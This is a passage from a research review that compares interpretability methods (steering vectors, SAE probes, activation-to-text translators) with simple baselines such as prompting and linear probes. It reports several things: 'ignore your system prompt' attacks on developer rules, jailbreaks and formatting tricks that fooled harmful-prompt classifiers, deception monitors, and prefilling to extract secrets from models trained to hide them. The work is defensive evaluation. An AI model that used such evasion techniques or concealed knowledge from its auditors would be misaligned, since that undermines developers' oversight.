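| Plain vector in AxBench | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Plain vector, retrained | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The retrained plain vector beat ReFT-r1 in every column. ReFT-r1 did not get the same new search, so this doesn't prove the plain vector is better. It does show that the baseline's score of 0.026 was due more to how it was trained than to its lack of a detection part.

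Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tested a baseline that is almost the same as ReFT-r1, except that its steering strength during training does not depend on how strongly the activations already express the concept. It scored 0.504 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.633 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for ReFT-r1. This amounts to an ablation of ReFT-r1's detection part, which seems to contribute nothing to steering, though it may still be useful for detection.

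Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, offer a theoretical account of how to train such vectors. The model only responds to the product $\alpha v$, so if the strength learns faster, the direction has to learn proportionally slower. For a model whose activations have $n$ numbers, they recommend learning rates that scale as

$$\eta_v \propto n^{-1/2}, \qquad \eta_\alpha \propto n^{1/2}$$

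With these rates, training finds the strength along with the direction, so nobody has to sample hundreds of answers per concept to choose a strength afterwards. Bao and colleagues also report that a vector trained this way can do better on AxBench when it is added only to some of the prompt's tokens and not to the model's answer.

### Training vectors on preferences

RePS uses pairs of responses to the same instruction $x$, one that expresses the concept ($y_c$) and an ordinary one ($y$). Training makes the first more probable relative to the second while the vector is active:

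$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log p_v(y_c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|} \log p_v(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_v$ is the steered model's probability, $|y_c|$ and $|y|$ are the lengths of the responses, and $\beta$ is larger when the unsteered model assigns $y_c$ a low probability. The training loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta^+)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, plus a similar term that favours the ordinary response when the direction is removed from the activations.

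A careful comparison between RePS and the retrained plain vector used the same data and the same number of tuning runs for both. RePS scored 0.07 higher on average on the Gemma-2 models. On the Gemma-3 models, RePS scored 1.230 against the plain vector's 1.219 at 12 billion parameters, and 1.269 against 1.228 at 27 billion. These Gemma-3 gaps are small, given that repeated runs with identical settings differed by up to 0.05. Most of the improvement since AxBench therefore came from better training of the plain vector, not from RePS's preference objective.

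Prompting remained clearly ahead on the two Gemma-3 models, scoring 1.486 and 1.547. The RePS vector beat prompting only on one of the two Gemma-2-2B sets.

BiPO, an earlier preference method, did much worse, scoring about 0.2 on Gemma-2. It rewards changes in probability relative to the unsteered model. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that this keeps the steered model too close to its usual behaviour, since an unsteered model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. In *Steering Gemini using BiPO vectors*, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried BiPO on a commercial model, and Wu and colleagues cite this as evidence that the method is less effective on models of production size. Few tests of steering on commercial models exist, because only the developer of a closed model has access to its activations.

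### Imitating a prompt

A prompt also changes a model's activations, since the activations at every later token depend partly on the prompt. To measure this change, Heyman and Vandeputte had a model write a response with a steering prompt, ran the same response through the model without the prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt's effect was strong on some tokens, such as those at the ends of sentences, and almost absent on others, whereas a fixed steering vector is applied with equal strength to every token.

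They therefore trained a replacement whose strength depends on the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \alpha \, \max(0,\; h \cdot w + b)\, v$$

Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $v$ to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. The best version does this at every layer. It scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B with the layer-20 concepts, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting.

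Heyman and Vandeputte emphasise the token-specific strength, but they changed the number of layers as well. Their results include all four combinations, each trained to imitate the prompted activations:

| Version | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, fixed strength | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| One layer, token-specific strength | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| All layers, fixed strength | 0.783 | 1.053 |
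| All layers, token-specific strength | 0.871 | 1.120 |

On AxBench, most of the gain over a single fixed vector comes from steering at every layer. On Gemma-2-2B, steering at all layers instead of one adds about 0.5, while the token-specific strength adds less than 0.1. On Gemma-2-9B, the token-specific strength adds nothing at one layer and 0.067 at all layers. It mattered more in another of the paper's tests, which steered models towards personality traits at a single layer.

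The replacement also had more resources than the prompt, with 72 training examples for each concept and a choice of steering strengths. The prompt was the same unoptimised one as in AxBench. The replacement's lead over prompting came from the concept rating, and on Gemma-2-2B its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction than the prompted ones.

Prompting was harder to beat on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the format of an answer. A script checks compliance, which avoids bias from a judge. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting succeeded 85.7% of the time and the best steering method 71.9%. On three smaller or older models, the best steering method was 3.5 points behind prompting on one and 2 and 7 points ahead on the other two. Some of the instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single direction trained for "sections"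 cannot represent. When those instructions were excluded, one version of the replacement beat prompting on three of the four models.

Steering and prompting also work together. On Gemma-2-9B, combining the prompt with a single-layer replacement raised the success rate from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral-7B, the success rate rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell by 6 points on a 100-point scale.

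### Is prompting an unfair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen write that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Results on AxBench give this some support. Prompting's score rose by half between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, probably because the larger model follows instructions better, while the scores of most steering methods hardly changed.

Whether it is unfair to compare steering with prompting depends on what the researchers claim. If they present steering as a practical way to control a model, prompting is the right comparison, since developers can prompt a model that has already been trained to follow instructions. Steered models benefit from that training too, because AxBench also grades how well they respond to the user's instruction. But if the researchers claim that a direction represents a concept inside the model, prompting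 is irrelevant, and the informative baselines are other directions, such as those of randomly chosen features. Jørgensen and Hansen hold a view close to this. They describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage that is of limited use in a product but helps in checking whether a feature's label is right.

Heyman and Vandeputte's personality tests only partly support the idea that prompting loses its advantage on behaviour that training discourages. The target traits were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. At equal coherence, their all-layer replacement scored 92.5 and 96.4 out of 100 on two Llama models, barely above prompting's 91.5 and 95.7. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 83.9 and prompting scored 71.6.

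Steering has a clearer advantage when the user works against the developer. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested 20 rules that forbade something, such as answering in emojis, while the user told the model to ignore its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). With the rule in the system prompt, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 scored 0.427 and the 27-billion one scored 0.275. With a RePS vector that suppressed the behaviour, they scored 0.870 and 0.734. The attack targeted prompts, and the vectors had training examples for each rule, so the gap may be smaller against an attacker who expects steering. Without an attack, prompting was better at suppressing ordinary AxBench concepts, scoring 1.297 against 1.035 for steering on the smaller model. The larger models were easier to persuade to ignore their system prompts, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the same instruction-following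 skill that makes prompting so effective elsewhere.

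## Probes on dictionary features compared with ordinary linear probes

Researchers also use SAE features for detection, for example to flag harmful requests or ungrammatical sentences. An SAE probe is a linear probe that takes a few SAE features as input instead of the raw activations. The obvious baseline is an ordinary linear probe, which takes less work because it doesn't require training a dictionary.

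### Why a dictionary might help

An ordinary probe on a model with nine billion parameters has several thousand weights, one for each number in the activation vector. With only 20 labelled examples, many sets of weights separate the two classes perfectly, and most of them rely partly on patterns that appear in those examples by chance.

An SAE probe has fewer ways to go wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built theirs by first ranking every feature $i$ by how much its average activity differs between the classes:

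$$D_i = |m_i^{+} - m_i^{-}|$$

Here $m_i^{+}$ is the feature's average activity on training examples with the property, and $m_i^{-}$ is its average on examples without the property. They kept the $k$ features with the largest differences between these averages and fitted a logistic regression (a linear probe that outputs a probability) on only those features. Suppose one feature averages 4.0 on texts about Italy and 0.1 on other texts, while another averages 1.2 and 1.1. The differences are 3.9 and 0.1, so a probe with $k = 1$ uses only the first feature.

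The SAE has learned its features from a huge amount of unlabelled text, which gives the probe information that a small labelled dataset lacks. If the features match real concepts, the probe should need fewer examples, be less sensitive to wrong labels, and rely less on accidental patterns that disappear when the inputs change. But an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so some information is lost. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore looked for an advantage mainly in difficult conditions, where they thought the benefit might outweigh the loss.

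### A test on 113 tasks

The study used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows from another. The probes used Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activations at the last token of each text. The five baseline methods, each tuned over ten settings, were logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes used 16 or 128 features from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million features.

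Kantamneni and colleagues then asked whether a practitioner who already has the five baselines would gain from adding SAE probes to the toolkit. For each task, the practitioner picks the method with the best validation AUROC and uses it on the test set. If $B$ is the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the gain is

$$G = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{pick from } B \cup S) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{pick from } B)$$

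Adding SAE probes to a practitioner's toolkit can reduce test performance. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and logistic regression scores 0.90, so the practitioner picks the SAE probe. If the SAE probe then scores 0.87 on test data and logistic regression scores 0.89, adding SAE probes has lowered the practitioner's test score by 0.02.

With up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested harder conditions, varying the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. They found no meaningful average gain from SAE probes at any point, although an SAE probe had the best validation score on up to 40 tasks. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this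 makes validation scores unreliable, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

The toolkit test is slightly biased against SAE probes, because each added probe increases the chance of selecting one that scored well on validation data by luck. But logistic regression also had a higher average AUROC than SAE probes in every condition when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two directly. A smaller bias favored SAE probes, because they used test scores to choose the dictionaries and values of $k$.

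The probes were tested on changed inputs in eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. The feature depended on the English words, although its description, "mentions of living rooms", suggested a concept.

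Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs had slightly higher probing scores, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Reading every token

These results seemed to conflict with earlier work at Anthropic. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, reported that SAE features could slightly outperform raw activations at detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons. On prompts translated into other languages and encodings, the AUROC was 0.96 for features and 0.90 for raw activations. (On the only test set that was not synthetic, the advantage disappeared.) Their SAE probes did not read only the last token. They used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt:

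$$\bar{z}_i = \max_t z_{t,i}$$

Taking the maximum across tokens suits SAE features, which are zero most of the time, because the maximum then records whether the concept came up at all. Bricken and colleagues pooled the raw activations in the same way. Using the same pooling for both puts the raw activations at a disadvantage, because a single coordinate of an activation vector usually has no meaning of its own. Taking each coordinate's maximum combines numbers from different tokens into a vector that may not represent anything, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that it works poorly.

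They built a better baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which learns one direction $q$ for where to look and another direction $v$ for what to look for:

$$s = \sum_t a_t \, (h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{h_u \cdot q}}$$

Suppose a text has three tokens, with values of 0, 3 and 0 for $h_t \cdot q$ and −1, 4 and −1 for $h_t \cdot v$. The second token gets 91% of the weight, and the score is 3.5. A plain average would give only 0.7, because it weights the one relevant token the same as the other two.

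Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on a random selection of 60 tasks and counted how often the SAE probe won.

| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Either, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

In the second row, unlike the first, the SAE probe could read the rest of the text, but the baseline still could not. A paper that stopped there could have reported a ninefold increase in the win rate and attributed it to the dictionary. Once the baseline could also read every token, the SAE probes lost more than half of their wins. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related data, but their comparison was like the one in the second row, with SAE probes that read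 many tokens and baselines that read only one.

These percentages come from small counts. They don't correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 60, but they match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so some tasks may have dropped out. Four wins are too few to say whether SAE probes have a real advantage on certain kinds of task. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of probe.

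### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had invested heavily in SAEs, tested them on a single safety task. They trained probes to recognise prompts in which the user wants something harmful, whether or not the model refuses. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others harmless, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. To test the probes on changed inputs, they used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless transformations, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

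An ordinary linear probe on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the changed inputs. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but their scores fell on the changed inputs. Smith and colleagues had predicted that a few good features would transfer better than an unrestricted probe.

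With the baseline at 0.999, SAE probes could have matched it but not meaningfully beaten it. The original SAEs were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies, so Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on real chat data. This closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe. In another test, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This probe did significantly worse on the changed inputs, which suggests that the reconstruction leaves out information about harmful intent.

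The data cleaning favoured the ordinary probe. The harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections and differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. Smith and colleagues noticed this by looking at which SAE features their probes used, and they removed the differences before the main comparison. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned to detect brackets. The researchers acknowledge that the cleaning slightly disadvantages the SAEs, although they think they could have found the problem another way with more time. Running both probes on the uncleaned data would have shown how much the cleaning mattered.

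After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. The ordinary probes worked better than the team expected, and it suggested using them as monitors for unsafe behaviour that need little compute.

### Finding the right feature

The AxBench study also tested detection. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used about 72 test passages, some of which contained a related word in a different sense. The table shows AUROC averaged over the two layers of each Gemma-2 model.

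| Method | Labelled examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 144 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 144 | 0.940 |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | None | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 144 | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 144 | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label text | None | 0.695 |

The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries, so the difference of 0.222 comes entirely from how Wu and colleagues picked the feature. The automatically written labels can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that recognised places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the labels for Italy would have missed it.

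The bag-of-words classifier only counts the words in a passage and has no access to the model. If a trivial predictor scores 0.5, the classifier achieves 94% of the difference in means' gain over that score. The SAE feature chosen with labelled data did better than the classifier at two of the four layers and worse at the other two. Wu and colleagues explain that this baseline exploits statistical quirks of generated text. Since the passages with and without a concept mostly came from different models, word choice alone may often be enough to tell them apart. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that a method has found a concept inside the model. The low score for features chosen by description is still informative, because it shows how often a developer who trusts the descriptions would pick a poor detector.

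### Random dictionaries

Even when a single feature detects a concept well, the SAE may not have learned that concept. Among tens of thousands of features, some will fit almost any property by chance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), using dictionaries whose training was restricted. One version kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values. Another froze the encoder, which largely determines when each feature is active, at its random starting values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

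Korznikov and colleagues report that, on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features, single-feature probes reached an accuracy of 0.69 on these baselines and 0.72 on fully trained SAEs, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The baselines also scored close to the trained SAEs on how well a language model could describe the features (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

The soft-frozen constraint leaves plenty of room for learning, so this version is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a direction perpendicular to that starting value. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

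The stricter versions show the differences between the measures more clearly. At one sparsity level, probes on the frozen decoder matched the fully trained SAE's accuracy of 0.70, and probes on the frozen encoder reached 0.65. But on the editing test, the two frozen versions scored about 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. They also reconstructed activations much worse. Training an SAE therefore improves editing and reconstruction, but the accuracy of single-feature probes barely reflects these gains.

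Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. If real SAEs behave similarly, a dictionary may lack the rare concept that a safety monitor needs. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of the method.

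### Single neurons

A dictionary should also be compared with the network's own neurons. Each transformer layer has thousands of them, and each adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. SAEs became popular largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

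In October 2026, Cammarata challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Counting positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how much weak activity one counts and what qualifies as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. However, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and found that the largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons on each token.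 That was a smaller share than the smallest Gemma 3 model needed, but about twenty times as many neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel's writer, and adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

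None of this shows that neurons make better probes than SAE features. In the most relevant test, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons without labelled data and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neither Kantamneni and colleagues' five baselines nor AxBench included single neurons. A matched comparison would choose $k$ neurons with the same formula and labelled examples as the $k$ SAE features. If the neurons did as well, the dictionary would add nothing to detection. In an older test that Kantamneni and colleagues cite, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) found that SAE features were worse than neurons at separating different kinds of geographic information.

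### Discovery as the purpose of SAEs

Part of the SAE probes' disadvantage may come from the choice of layer. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A model could represent a concept with one clear feature at an earlier layer and spread it over many features by layer 20. An ordinary probe can add up many weak signals, but a probe limited to 16 features may miss most of them. A fairer toolkit would include both kinds of probe at several layers. But the choice of layer can't explain every failure, because the "living room" feature was nearly perfect at layer 20 in English and failed only when the language changed.

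A more basic objection is that even an ideal dictionary might not produce better probes. In reply to Smith and colleagues, Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that their experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. That hypothesis could be false even if an SAE had found every concept correctly. Kantamneni and colleagues also accept that a model's true features might help a probe only slightly. But the size of the gap worried Smith and colleagues. A linear probe found a useful direction for harmful intent and their SAEs did not, which counts against SAEs as a practical tool whatever the reason.

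The main defence of SAEs is that they can reveal things nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a known property. Bricken and colleagues, for example, looked at texts that activated their classifier's most important SAE features and found that it had learned to treat instructions about academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE-based classifier and the ordinary one judged almost all of them harmless. They tried the same search with raw activations and found only phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which rarely fooled either classifier.

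That baseline was also weak, because it examined individual coordinates of the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues instead took a whole logistic-regression probe, trained to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing, and ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text to see where it responded most strongly. It responded mainly to punctuation. In the dataset used to train it, the generated texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An SAE feature had revealed this flaw in the dataset first, but the ordinary probe was enough to find it.

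An ordinary probe combines all its evidence into one score, which may hide the second or third most important cue. With SAE features, each cue can be examined separately. Kantamneni and colleagues describe this as a theoretical advantage but did not measure it.

In one case, an SAE feature did better than the baseline. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a standard grammar dataset. On those examples, the feature matched the vote much more often than logistic regression trained on the original labels did. But its overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have done somewhat worse on the other 75%. Logistic regression could also identify many of the sentences that were wrongly labelled grammatical.

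Marks sees more value in using SAE features to remove a known but unwanted cue when no data isolate it. In one experiment, a classifier meant to predict people's professions from short biographies had learned to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues removed the SAE features that seemed to concern gender, without needing labelled data that separated gender from profession. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still expects the approach to be useful where no such shortcut exists.

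SAEs now also have competitors for discovery. One is the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into understandable parts. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses more on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they do not put into words.

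## Reading a model's internals compared with questioning it

Ordinary probes and SAE probes both read activations. An auditor can also leave the activations alone and question the model, or have a second model read the conversation. Researchers call such methods black-box, because they use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods use its activations or weights. Many papers on white-box methods never check whether a black-box one would have done as well. What a reader needs to know is the gain from internal access:

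$$G = M_{\text{with access}} - \max(M_{\text{without access}})$$

The gain from access to a model's internals is the white-box tool's success rate minus that of the best black-box method available to the auditor. Black-box methods include chatting with the model and editing the prompt to see what changes. Suppose a white-box tool uncovers a model's hidden habit in 60% of attempts, chatting does so in 55%, and guessing does so in 10%. If chatting is the best black-box method, access adds 5 points, not the 50 points measured against guessing.

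In the simplest matched design, the same grader does the same task twice, once with access to the model's internals and once without. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) uses this design to compare a monitor that reads only the text with one that also receives a deception probe's score for each token. It describes the improvement as weak but encouraging.

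### Searching for what a model believes

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), looks for a model's beliefs without asking for them and without labelled answers. It writes out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). It subtracts each group's average activation, so that a probe can't simply detect the word "Yes". It then trains a linear probe $p$ to minimise

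$$\left(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right)^2 + \min\left(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right)^2$$

The first term penalises the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second penalises it for giving both answers a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, a modest gain over a real black-box baseline. *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search (CCS)* (Emmons, 2023) then showed that a much simpler method reached 97% of CCS's accuracy. This method takes the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair and uses the main direction along which these differences vary. With accuracies around 70%, CCS's special loss function therefore added only about 2 points.

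Random directions were also a surprisingly strong baseline, averaging 75% accuracy on the easiest datasets in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023). For most datasets, Roger also found more than 20 mutually perpendicular directions about as accurate as the one from CCS, so CCS had not located a unique "truth" direction.

The loss has no term for truth. A probe can reach zero loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of the question, outputting 1 and 0 when the property is present and 0 and 1 when it is absent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) added one of two random words to each prompt and found that the probe could learn to detect the word instead of the answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the underlying assumption that, once the yes/no difference is removed, knowledge is the most prominent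 remaining feature.

These comparisons still support using contrast pairs, which make information about correct answers easy to read from activations even with simple methods, but they undermine the claim that consistency alone identifies a model's beliefs.

### Translating activations into text

Other white-box methods use a language model to translate activations into sentences. Patchscopes copies one token's activation into a second run of a model, and the model then completes a prompt about that activation. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about the activations of a whole text. Earlier papers tested both on facts such as the currency of a country named in the text.

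In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) added the missing control by giving the same model the original text and the question, with no activations. The table shows average accuracy on six kinds of fact.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

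Access to the model's internals did not improve results on Llama and made them worse on Ministral. Patchscopes did worst, even though it produced an answer for every layer of the second model and only one had to be correct.

The translators may simply have recovered the input text. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, then had Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. Llama's accuracy averaged 0.64, the same as LIT's.

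A better test needs facts that the target model knows and the translator does not. Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people, with six attributes such as favourite food and sport. Both translators scored 0.00 on all six. When the researchers trained the translator on such biographies too, LIT averaged 0.24. But it averaged 0.27 when only the translator had learned about these people, so it seems to have answered from its own memory.

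The zeros are weaker evidence against the translators than they might seem, because the activations may have contained little for any method to read. In the version where both models had learned the biographies, a linear probe also averaged only 0.25.

Tests of newer translators have been harder. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer free-form questions about activations, and *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests it on information absent from the input text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question, and is trained to produce descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but they acknowledge that a model given the full input would probably score high on all five of their tests. Those tests can compare NLAs with one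 another, but they can't measure $G$.

Several of the same researchers later tested how well a predictor model could judge whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour, with and without white-box tools (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026, *Would this change your answer?*). An agent first found odd behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to real user prompts, and edited the prompts to look for causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. The predictor then judged whether the edit would change the behaviour for 1,294 claims about such edits. It read the transcript and, in some versions, could also call a white-box tool up to five times. The table gives the predictor's AUROC.

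| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools clearly hurt Gemini. More tool calls and an overnight search for better prompts made no difference. Some of the researchers had built these tools, so the team is unlikely to have designed the set-up to make them fail.

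The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the edited part caused the behaviour, they stated this in only 0.6% of cases. They could also mislead the predictor. Gemma once looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user had not mentioned, because the name was a default setting in an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

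Karvonen and colleagues also ran a black-box control on four case studies from the NLA paper, in which the tool had suggested why a model behaved strangely. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Thinking of the right cause was therefore relatively easy, at least in these cases, but an auditor would still have to find out which guess was correct.

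*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) help a judge pick the true account of a conversation from a set of similar false ones. On a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect, the judge scored 92% to 100% with the transcript. With the NLA description instead, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The transcript was bound to do at least as well here, because a model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the conversation than the text does.

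Denamganaï's second test was to determine whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. This is more informative than the first test because the transcript doesn't show whether it had. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect from the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, so that information was lost in the translation to text.

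Even so, a black-box reader can sometimes guess the effect of a hint. In a similar test by Karvonen and colleagues, Opus 4.8 read only the transcripts and caught 75% of the cases in which a hint had changed Qwen3-8B's answer to an exam question, and it wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Some of this success probably came from Opus knowing the right answers, a shortcut that Denamganaï removed.

NLAs are still changing quickly. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes descriptions more useful but also adds unsupported details, and they propose a training signal that limits these details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, improved results on auditing tests by using activations from several layers and positions. They also found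 that long training can make some auditing results worse.

### Auditing models with planted secrets

Researchers can train a model to keep a secret, so that the right answer is known, and then check whether an auditor finds it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained each model to hide a word it gave hints about, an encoded instruction it followed, or the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor.

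The best black-box method was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Prefilling and a related method, having the model write the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender. White-box tools also helped with those two, but less. Almost no method worked for the secret word when the auditor asked about it directly.

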